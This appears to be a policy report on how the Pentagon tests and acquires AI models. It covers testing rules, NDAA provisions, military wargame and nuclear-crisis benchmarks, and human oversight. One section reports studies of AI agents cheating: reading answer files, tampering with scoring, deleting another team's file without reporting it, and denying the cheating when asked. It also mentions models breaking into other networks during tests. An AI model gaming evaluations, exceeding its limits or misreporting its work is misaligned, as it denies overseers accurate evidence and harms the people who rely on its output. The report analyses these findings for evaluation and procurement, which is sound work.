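The Pentagon's basic testing policy is DoD Instruction 5000.89, *Test and Evaluation*, issued in November 2020. It binds the military departments and the program offices that buy through the formal acquisition pathways. A vendor is bound only by the requirements repeated in its contract, which is how FEMA ended up with a tool but no way to make the vendor test it further. On the software pathway, a program office must write a Test Strategy that explains how it will check the product against its specification and then show that it works for its users. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) finds that the instruction favors automated data collection and reusable test scripts, and is less specific about systems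 whose output varies from run to run.

DoDM 5000.101, a 2024 manual from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, specifically covers AI-enabled systems. It divides testing into tests of the model, the integrated system and operational use. According to Courtney, it also requires program managers to have a process for detecting and responding to changes in performance after fielding. CDAO published test frameworks the same year, with advice on AI-specific measures and on mapping the conditions in which a system works. Those frameworks are guidance that offices are not required to follow.

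It is unclear how much of this applies to a subscription to a commercial chatbot. Lugo and Davis distinguish programs in which the program office integrates and verifies the AI itself from purchases of licenses and platforms such as GenAI.mil. The Pentagon designed its test instruction for the first kind, but it acquired most of the language models that military personnel use today through licenses or prototype agreements.

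The Pentagon is also trying to buy better testing tools. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, took proposals until 24 March 2026 for an "evaluation harness", software that runs different companies' models through tasks and scores them. The Pentagon is running the project, called Mystic Depot, with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The specification, given in Jamison (2026), *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, requires the harness to handle adversarial tests and tests of agents, and to measure whether people working with a model do better than either alone. Bidders also had to offer methods for building benchmarks that vendors could not easily game, covering unclassified, secret and top secret work. If the harness works, an office could test a new release on its own tasks in days, though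 someone would still have to write the tasks and check the answers.

Congress has gone further than the Pentagon by putting assessment into law. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization act, requires a team led by CDAO to write a standard framework for assessing the models the Department uses. The framework must contain performance standards, testing procedures, documentation requirements and time periods for validation. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of the use, and set up a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses. This is close to the approval by use described in the previous section.

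| Deadline | What section 1533 requires |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The team exists |
| 1 January 2027 | The Secretary has named lead organizations for different fields of AI use |
| 1 June 2027 | The team has finished the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | The Department has assessed all its major AI systems |

There appears to be no public confirmation that the Pentagon set up the team by June. This is only weak evidence that it missed the deadline, because the act requires only that it brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of each step, and the briefing need not be public.

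Even on schedule, the framework will arrive 18 months after the act became law. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) argue in *The NDAA* that this may be too slow, since companies release leading models many times a year. They also criticize the definition of a "major" system, which must have at least 500 users in the Department each year and be tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil probably qualifies, but a targeting aid used by 40 analysts does not, however harmful its errors might be. The team could still extend the framework to small systems, since its duties cover models generally, but the law sets no deadline for assessing small systems.

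*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025) addresses a more practical need, a safe place for staff to try things. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where people can experiment with models without affecting live systems. The act gave CDAO until 1 April 2026 to form a task force that would pool the Department's existing sandboxes and streamline their security approvals, and until 1 August to brief Congress on its goals. Again, the act requires no public notice. A sandbox suits early testing, but Basumallik and colleagues observe that the section does little to explain when an experiment is ready to leave it.

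Intelligence agencies must separately set testing standards for common uses of AI, under a section listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

### How much the written guidance settles

Lugo and Davis tested the rules by taking two imaginary programs through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying custom software. One was an AI system that combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flight routes. Wherever the program office would have to write a plan or make a decision, Lugo and Davis looked for guidance. They coded it as explicit if it contained a direct mandate, role, trigger or content requirement, partial if it was relevant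 but too vague to apply consistently, and absent if they found nothing useful.

| Area | Rating for the targeting program | Main documents | What Lugo and Davis found lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | Program Protection Plan, Intellectual Property Strategy, Data Strategy | Minimum standards for the origin, labeling and versions of training data |
| Testing | Explicit | Test Strategy with CDAO's guidance | AI-specific content in the core instructions |
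| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | Cybersecurity Strategy, Program Protection Plan | A record linking data, model, software and fielded configuration |
| Management after fielding | Partial | Product Support Strategy | Set triggers for retraining or fresh approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | Acquisition Strategy, responsible-AI policy | A review gate or standard criterion for a decision |

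For the flight planner, they judged the existing guidance generally sufficient in all five areas. This suggests that the gaps are specific to AI and don't come from vague software policy in general. They recommend creating a branch of the pathway for AI programs and writing the missing items into its required documents.

The explicit rating that makes testing look strong in the matrix depends on reading the mandatory instructions together with CDAO's advisory frameworks. An office that doesn't know about the frameworks could satisfy the instructions with tests designed for software that gives the same answer every time. The rating is therefore better evidence that good advice exists than that offices have to follow it.

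The study has several limits. One author did all the coding because only he had worked in defense acquisition. The study doesn't go beyond planning, and the AI program it examines is not a chatbot. Lugo and Davis expect the findings to apply less well to simpler deployments such as GenAI.mil. Their list of documents dates from November 2025 and omits the manual on AI-enabled systems, which might have strengthened the case for the explicit rating. Hegseth's January order to revise AI guidance may have changed the advisory half.

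Courtney found that each armed service's test authority decides for itself what counts as enough evidence. The authorities differ on which statistical methods are valid, how large samples should be and which attacks a system must withstand. Courtney gives the example of an AI tool that the Air Force has certified for predicting faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, its testers would have no obligation even to read the Air Force's results. Some repetition is sensible, since salt water and a different engine could change the error rate. But the Navy could reasonably accept the Air Force's evidence on the parts that stay the same and focus its own testing on the turbines. Courtney's paper is one officer's policy analysis and includes no count of how often the services repeat each other's work.

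### Speed against proof

In a January Department of War memorandum, Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. He directs the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board "with authority to waive non-statutory requirements", and tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

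The board can waive most of the rules described above because the test instruction, the manual and CDAO's frameworks are all Pentagon policy. It cannot waive the parts that repeat a statute, or the assessments that section 1533 requires. A separate law requires the largest weapons programs to complete operational testing before full production, but it does not apply to a chatbot subscription. Until the framework exists, the Pentagon could therefore put a language model into service after very little testing without breaking any law on testing. The memorandum does not require the board to publish its waivers, give reasons or find substitute evidence.

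The case for fielding a model before testing it is serious. Courtney puts the usual wait for permission to run software on a military network at three to six months or more, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model. Meanwhile, troops keep using the older model, which may make more mistakes, or have no model at all. Field use also reveals problems that laboratory testers would not think of. The memorandum calls for putting AI "in operators' hands" and gathering feedback "within days not years". Two million weekly users generate more trials in a morning than a test office could run in a year, and if the tool drafts memos, most of its failures waste a few minutes.

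But a trial provides evidence only if someone checks the results. When a summary leaves out an enemy contact, an analyst who reads only the summary won't know to report the error. Users will therefore report many problems like slow logins but few of the errors that matter most to an intelligence office. Fast feedback is also of little use where the first error may be fatal. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) begins with Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, in which Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System. If an error contributes to a strike on the wrong building, a correction that reaches the vendor three days later is too late to help the people inside.

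Skipping tests may not save time. Operators who see a tool fail early tend to stop using it, and Courtney lists programs that users reject after poor testing among the drawbacks of the present approach. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report separate from the acquisition audit, likewise describes responsible development as letting troops adopt AI "quickly and confidently".

In a section on security, Congress told the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing risk. Basumallik and colleagues contrast this with Hegseth's memorandum, which in their view "seemingly prized speed above all else", and urge Congress to check that the Pentagon does this weighing.

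Much of the disagreement disappears if the amount of testing depends on the use. Courtney proposes a joint board that would certify low-risk office tools in 72 hours using automated checks. Intelligence and logistics aids would take 15 days if another service had already certified them, and targeting systems would go through the full process. Those periods are Courtney's guesses and the paper has no cost estimates, but the general approach is sound. Waiving an operational test for a letter-drafting tool loses little, because every user in effect tests it and can see the result. But for a system that feeds target files, the operational test is the only stage at which anyone would learn whether real analysts catch its errors. If the board waives such a test, it should at least record which evidence is missing, who accepted the risk and when the waiver expires.

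Preparation also shortens the delay. An office that already has 1,500 scored reports and a test harness can test a new release within the memorandum's 30-day deadline. If it starts collecting reports only on the day of the release, it can't finish in time and will come to see testing as the obstacle.

### Who should do the testing

The 2025 prototype agreements require vendors to give the Pentagon risk forecasts, partly to help it "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf objects to the conflict of interest, and she told The Intercept that companies' forecasts favor risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. A forecast that rivals are about to pull ahead also gives the Pentagon a reason to buy more, and one about a distant catastrophe draws attention away from more ordinary failures, such as a summary that omits a line. Khlaaf wants independent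 assessment instead.

She also pointed to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing, and questioned whether such firms are fit to help design safeguards. The episodes do cast doubt on the firms' control of their own tests. But the public knows about them because the companies reported them, so self-reporting sometimes reveals facts that embarrass the company. A buyer still cannot know what a company left out, so a vendor's admission of weakness is more useful to the buyer than a reassurance.

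Testing can be independent of the vendor. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon's framework to include procedures for using other agencies' assessments, so a program office could use these results for general abilities and focus its own testing on military tasks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon lead its own tests of mission-specific abilities and keep the benchmarks in a shared repository.

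Testers also need independence from the people who want the program to succeed. A program manager whose superiors track deployment speed every month has a reason to choose easy tasks, even when no vendor is involved. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation exists partly to counter this. In May 2025, Secretary Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff, though its size may have changed since. In December 2025, Congress barred the Secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational tests unless he first gives Congress a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service. A separate group that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

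CDAO has the hardest position because it has to speed up the delivery of AI while its chief, under section 1533, heads the team that will write the assessment framework. A defense official told MeriTalk that the Pentagon had placed CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering to create "a powerful innovation engine". Hegseth told the same under secretary to establish the Barrier Removal Board, so one official oversees both the office that will write the test standards and the board that can waive the Pentagon's existing ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, some analysts have the opposite worry, that the move will add bureaucracy and slow AI down.

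One advantage of this arrangement is that CDAO knows the models and vendors better than most outside testers do. The Pentagon could keep using that expertise to design tests but, for uses where errors are dangerous, give the final scoring to people who do not answer to the same under secretary. They would need the same access to the system as the program office, because testers who can't get the model's version history, settings and logs will struggle to explain the failures they find. For a commercial model, the contract has to guarantee that access.

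## What military benchmarks and simulated crises can show

Preparing 1,500 scored test cases takes a long time, so a program office will be tempted to rely on tests that others have already run. Since 2024, researchers have tested commercial models on the law of war, put them in charge of imaginary countries and asked them for advice in nuclear crises. Some of the results are alarming, but it is not obvious what they imply about a tool that a headquarters wants to buy.

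### When a score is valid

A test is valid for a buyer if its score measures the ability the buyer cares about and predicts how the system will perform in use. A score can measure the right ability without predicting performance. For example, a quiz on map symbols measures an ability that a planning tool needs, but a tool that passes may still produce bad plans.

A score can also mislead because the model may have reached the answer without using the ability being tested. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the realistic setting. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) checked how 22 models got their answers on 23 hacking tasks. Some had searched the web for published solutions or read the answer file from the test's own infrastructure. On average, the models passed 41.5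 percent of the time, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. A buyer who relied on the pass rate would have overestimated the models' hacking skill by about 60 percent.

### Knowing the rules of war

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know the rules that American forces fight under. Three commercial models wrote its 519 multiple-choice questions from clauses in the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps training text on rules of engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation, and people checked each question against its source. The paper reports testing 21 models, but its results table lists 20, with scores from 81.1 to 95.4 percent. Refusal rates were 1.7 percent or lower.

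In one question, an attack with a significant military advantage will probably kill 15 civilians. The right answer is that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. The wrong answers are that any civilian death rules out the attack, and that civilians killed incidentally have no protection. Most people could pick the right one without legal training. The question doesn't test the difficult judgment a commander has to make, which is whether 15 deaths are excessive for this particular target. Other questions have little to do with combat, such as one about an ethics official's duty to answer queries about a general's financial disclosure.

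Johns and colleagues suggest that procurement officers could use the benchmark as a "gatekeeping mechanism", but warn that a strong score shows competence at structured judgments, not readiness for autonomous use. The evidence supports the warning better than the suggestion. The top nine models scored between 93.9 and 95.4 percent, and with 519 questions the sampling error is about plus or minus two points, so the benchmark would hardly distinguish between them. It is more useful for the small models that a force might run on hardware in the field. Mistral 7B got nearly one question in five wrong, which is a good reason not to use it for advice on the rules of engagement. However, the models answered without access to the manual, and a legal reference tool that included it might do better.

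### Choosing targets

GPT-4o shared the top score on the ARMOR benchmark. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested the same model in simulated wars, and it ordered strikes on purely civilian targets in about a third of them. Evidently, a model can state the rule on sparing civilians and still order attacks that violate it.

In each of Drinkall's simulations, six imaginary nations, all run by the same model, fight an air war for 14 turns. Every turn, each nation chooses up to three actions from a menu of 30. Half of the actions are strikes, split evenly among military targets such as airbases, dual-use targets such as power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 wars per model, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

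| Model | Wars with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per war | Dual-use strikes per war |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The number of civilian strikes differed by a statistically significant amount only between LLaMA and Gemini. LLaMA was also significantly more likely than either of the others to hit a civilian target at least once. The models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes, which may be lawful.

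The share of wars with a civilian strike makes the models' behavior sound worse than it is. Six nations making three choices in each of 14 turns have up to 252 chances to pick a civilian target. Choosing at random from the menu would produce about 42 civilian strikes per war, and LLaMA averaged fewer than four. An occasional strike on a hospital is still a grave failure, but it calls for a check on every recommended target, since the models already mostly follow the rule against striking civilians.

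Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use strike a casualty score based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average score rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A single-question test would miss this increase. But Drinkall concedes that offering a menu in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression, and the study has no human players for comparison.

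### Simulated nuclear crises

Drinkall adapted the simulation from a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, which began this line of research. Rivera's team had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run imaginary nations. All five escalated at the start, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare.

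In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate game in which two models lead rival nuclear powers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both announce an intention, which they need not follow, and then choose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions range from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. In 95 percent of them, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, a player threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that were concessions.

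The models also behaved differently under time pressure. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one in six of its appearances and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one time frame may be dangerous in another, and that evaluators should test several. This is sensible advice, but the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

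Much of the escalation follows from the rules of the game. After each turn, the side that escalated further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins outright. The game cannot end in a negotiated settlement. Both players can see the results of earlier turns, so a model trying to win has little reason to concede anything. The briefings matter too. One described a leader as unpredictable and very tolerant of risk, and Gemini's remarks about exploiting a reputation for unpredictability partly repeat that description.

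Payne replies that all three models had the same briefings, played both sides and still behaved in recognizably different ways. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not support the figure of 95 percent, which could be much lower under rules that rewarded compromise.

A second nuclear study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), shows how much a test's set-up affects its results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked eight models to recommend one of a few fixed options to a named state, instead of having them play a game. Two experts in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios, 76 on escalation in a crisis and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it, although its predecessor had used tactical nuclear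 weapons in 86 percent of its appearances in Payne's games.

Part of this gap comes from the number of decisions in each game. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 31, counting both players. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, just under half of the games would include it. The rest presumably comes from the scoring rules, the tension that builds over earlier turns and the differences between model versions. Headline figures for how often "AI" uses nuclear weapons therefore depend mostly on the game.

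Nuclear threats were more common than nuclear use. Together they made up 8 percent of escalation responses for ERNIE 4.5 and 23 percent for GLM-4.7, the lowest and highest shares among the models tested. Both models are Chinese. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats so readily could make them seem normal.

### Asking the same question twice

Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options. These are the results for the escalation scenarios:

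| Model | All five answers agree | Answers mix nuclear and non-nuclear options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

For a quarter of the prompts, a staff officer could therefore get a recommendation to threaten or use nuclear weapons, then ask again and get a milder one. Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of responses, so the most consistent model is not necessarily the safest.

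Small additions to the text changed some models' answers. When the team added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option, the rate of nuclear threats and use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Jensen and colleagues also review earlier work with similar results. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a military crisis prompt, or running it again, changed models' decisions. Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese rather than English, which is relevant to allied forces that work in other languages.

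The country the model was advising had a larger effect. Across all eight models, the rate averaged 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. An American planner asking for advice would see the restrained behavior, while an analyst using the same model to predict North Korea's next move would see the aggressive behavior. The benchmark cannot show whether the aggressive behavior is a fair forecast or a caricature, because its questions have no correct answers. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling the difference a bias.

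Behavior in one domain was a poor guide to behavior in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Some of that may be because the arms-control test forced a yes or no. When the researchers reran a few of its prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice, models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

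Military officers reviewed some of the scenarios and judged all of those valid. Their review suggests that the scenarios are realistic, but not that a model's multiple-choice answers predict the advice it would give a real staff. Nobody has yet compared the two. The team includes researchers from Scale AI, which also builds planning tools for the Pentagon, but the team has published the prompts and responses for others to check.

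### Cheating on ordinary tasks

For many purchases, it matters more whether an agent does the job it was given or only appears to. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on everyday tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a set boundary, or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. A logistics agent could similarly clear its backlog at another unit's expense.

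OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, the highest. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI all supply GenAI.mil, though not necessarily with these versions.

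A buyer should treat these scores as applying to individual models, not to companies. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, scored 8.0 and 18.6 percent, so a buyer can infer little about a model's cheating rate from the fact that Google made it. A good result on this trait also does not guarantee good results on others. Astra cheated least, but it is also the model that guessed so freely on Artificial Analysis' factual questions.

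Small gaps in the ranking deserve little weight, because a model that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 percent. A single scenario could account for the difference between Astra and Claude. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios, so a quirk of one task cannot explain its score.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such cheating is a warning about how a model will behave in high-stakes settings. InternetUA cites some support for this view in research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But that research concerns what training does to a model, and a buyer has only a test score.

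The reverse inference is weaker, because a model that behaves well on easy tasks may still cheat on hard ones. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder variants, where honest solutions were more difficult to find. Thaman also found that simple changes to the environment cut cheating by 88 percent without lowering the models' success at the tasks. The integrator can therefore greatly reduce cheating by removing the shortcuts.

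Instructions help less. Kouremetis told the models not to cheat and warned that they would fail if they did, which reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is also unreliable. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that all five models tested by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated on hacking tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

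### From a simulation to a purchase

The objection that prompts shape the outcome is largely right about the headline rates, so Payne's 95 percent and Drinkall's 67 percent should not be read as the chance that a fielded system will recommend something terrible. The objection is much weaker against comparisons in which every model faced the same prompts, and Drinkall, Payne, Jensen and Gray Swan all found large differences in such comparisons. It does not apply to the finding that models contradict themselves, since Jensen's team got different answers by changing only the order of the options.

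A more practical problem is that vendors have since replaced the models the military studies tested, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. An office choosing between current models should ignore the old scores and rerun the tests, which is feasible because Payne has published the game's code and Jensen's team has published its prompts. Vendors can read those materials too, so the office should keep the format but write new scenarios. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for the same reason.

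In these simulated crises the model plays the head of state, but in a headquarters it would draft options for an officer who has superiors, lawyers and a career to think about. The simulations are therefore poor predictions of what a force would do, but better evidence of what options the model might give the officer. If a planning tool offers three courses of action and never includes a concession, the commander may not notice the omission. An acquisition office can test for this by giving the tool several dozen old exercise scenarios and counting how often its options include the restrained choice that the instructors considered reasonable.

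Human players also escalate, so an escalation rate for models means little without one for people. Neither the benchmark by Jensen's team nor Drinkall's study has this baseline. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people in a US–China wargame without nuclear options. As Jensen and colleagues summarize it, the models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but those models are now old. Drinkall cites a hypothesis by the scholar John Emery that abstract, computer-assisted wargames make nuclear use more likely because they hide its human toll. If so, the format causes some of the aggression in both people and models. Officers from the unit that will use the tool could play the same scenarios in an afternoon or two, which would give the office the human baseline it currently lacks.

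A good score should only qualify a model for the next round of testing. It shows that the model can do something under one set of conditions, which may be easier than the buyer's. A bad score is more informative, because it proves that a failure exists. Better instructions, an attached manual or a safer environment may fix the problem, so a bad score need not end the purchase. But the vendor or integrator should have to show that the failure does not recur in the system they are offering.

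When models differ widely, the choice of model matters and testing several is worth the money. When they differ little, as the leaders on ARMOR do, the office can choose on price or security instead. Wide variation between runs of one model is a reason to change how people use it. Software could ask the model an important question five times and show the user how the answers split, because a single answer doesn't show whether the model answers consistently.

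## Human judgment over model output

As a purchase requirement, human judgment means that a named person decides what to do with a model's output and has the information, time and authority to reject it. A promise to keep "a human in the loop" usually guarantees much less. For example, showing an officer how five answers split is useful only if the officer has the time and knowledge to tell which is right.

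### Approval, intervention and detection

The phrase can refer to any of three arrangements. A person may have to approve each output before it has any effect. A person may be able to stop a system that otherwise acts on its own. Or a person may be able to notice, in practice, when the output is wrong.

The power to approve a recommendation, the ability to detect a mistake, and the ability to intervene can each exist without the others. A major who approves 300 recommendations an hour has full power of approval but almost no chance of detecting a mistake. A gunner may detect that an air-defense system is tracking a friendly aircraft, but cannot intervene if the missile launches in two seconds and the stop command takes five.

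| Form of oversight | What a buyer can check | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The system does nothing until a logged-in user accepts the output | The user accepts everything |
| Intervention | The stop command works, and how quickly | The harm is done before anyone reacts |
| Detection | The share of planted errors that ordinary users catch at working speed | The user lacks the source, the time or the expertise |

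A program office can inspect the software to confirm that it lets users approve model output and intervene. Users' ability to detect errors depends on the software, the data and the users themselves, so only operational testing can measure it.

Detecting errors matters most when a language model only advises, because the model takes no action itself and a person is always formally in charge. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, gives a second-hand account of an intelligence analysis that a person wrote using false claims from an AI model. If the account is accurate, having a human author did not keep the false claims out.

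### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on human control of weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot.

DoD Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and needs no such review. Both kinds require realistic testing, trained operators and controls that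 they can readily understand.

Directive 3000.09 governs weapon systems, so it does not ordinarily cover a language model that summarizes reports or suggests targets to a staff. Even in a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find and point out potential targets if an operator keeps control over which ones to engage. The limit Anthropic sought, according to Fortune (2026), likewise concerned fully autonomous weapons rather than advice. A buyer who cites the directive in a contract for a planning chatbot adds very little. The commander's duties under the law of war still apply, but they don't set requirements for the vendor's product.

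The boundary is less clear when advice feeds directly into a weapon. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* describes how users can automate parts of the platform behind Maven until a person only approves the target and the software links sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. Read literally, the directive would probably treat this combination as semi-autonomous, since an operator selects the target. But an operator who sees only the machine's recommendation and has a few seconds to respond is approving a target without having detected it. A program office should get a written legal opinion before it connects a language model to such a chain.

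The Pentagon can change the directive without new legislation. A law enacted in December 2023 requires it to notify the congressional defense committees of a change within 30 days, but does not require it to notify the public, so an office should confirm the current text before writing it into a contract.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose a system examines 10,000 objects in satellite images, of which 100 are real targets, and correctly classifies 95 percent of the targets and 95 percent of the other objects. It flags 95 of the 100 targets. It also flags 5 percent of the other 9,900 objects, which adds 495 false alarms. About one in six of its 590 flags is a real target.

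More generally, let *p* be the share of objects that are targets, *s* the share of targets that the system flags, and *f* the share of non-targets that it flags. The share of flags that are correct is then *ps* / (*ps* + *f*(1 − *p*)). This is 16 percent in the example, but it would be 95 percent if half the objects were targets. A vendor who tests on an even mix can therefore report a figure that is accurate but useless to a force searching a city, where targets are rare. The buyer should state what share of objects are targets and have the vendor test on that mix.

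A reviewer who approves all 95 real targets must also reject at least 490 of the 495 false alarms for no more than one in 20 approved targets to be wrong. An analyst who goes through all 590 flags in an eight-hour shift has 49 seconds for each. At ten minutes per flag, the review takes 98 hours, or about twelve analysts working one shift each. Nobody can say in advance how much time is enough, but the office can find out by testing analysts on flags with known answers under several time limits and seeing where their error rate stops falling.

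Extra time helps little if the analyst sees only the system's conclusion. To judge a flagged building, an analyst would need the image and its date, an older image for comparison, the reason for the flag, the date someone last verified the database entry, and any known civilian sites nearby. At least some of this has to come from a source the system did not use. A second check that is also right 95 percent of the time, and whose errors are independent of the system's, would cut the 495 false alarms to about 25, but it would also reject about five real targets. Nearly four in five of the remaining flags would then be right. A reviewer who consults the same outdated database as the system will repeat its errors and may remove none of the false alarms.

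With a much more accurate system, an analyst who has seen 500 correct flags in a row has little reason to study the next one closely.

### How readily people defer

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias, which leveled off among the most knowledgeable. This is a reason not to rely on a one-hour introductory course, although the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not test courses.

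Colin Holbrook and colleagues used a task closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, then identified one and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, most participants reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. Deferring is reasonable for someone who is unsure and believes the adviser knows more. But the participants could not tell that the robot's advice was random, and users of fielded systems often cannot tell whether the advice they get is reliable.

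Similar evidence exists for language models, though it comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases each, with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the doctors whose advice had no deliberate errors. All 44 had completed 20 hours of AI training, so training of that length evidently does not remove the problem. The study had no group working without advice, so some of the gap may come from the first group missing correct advice on three cases rather than from being misled.

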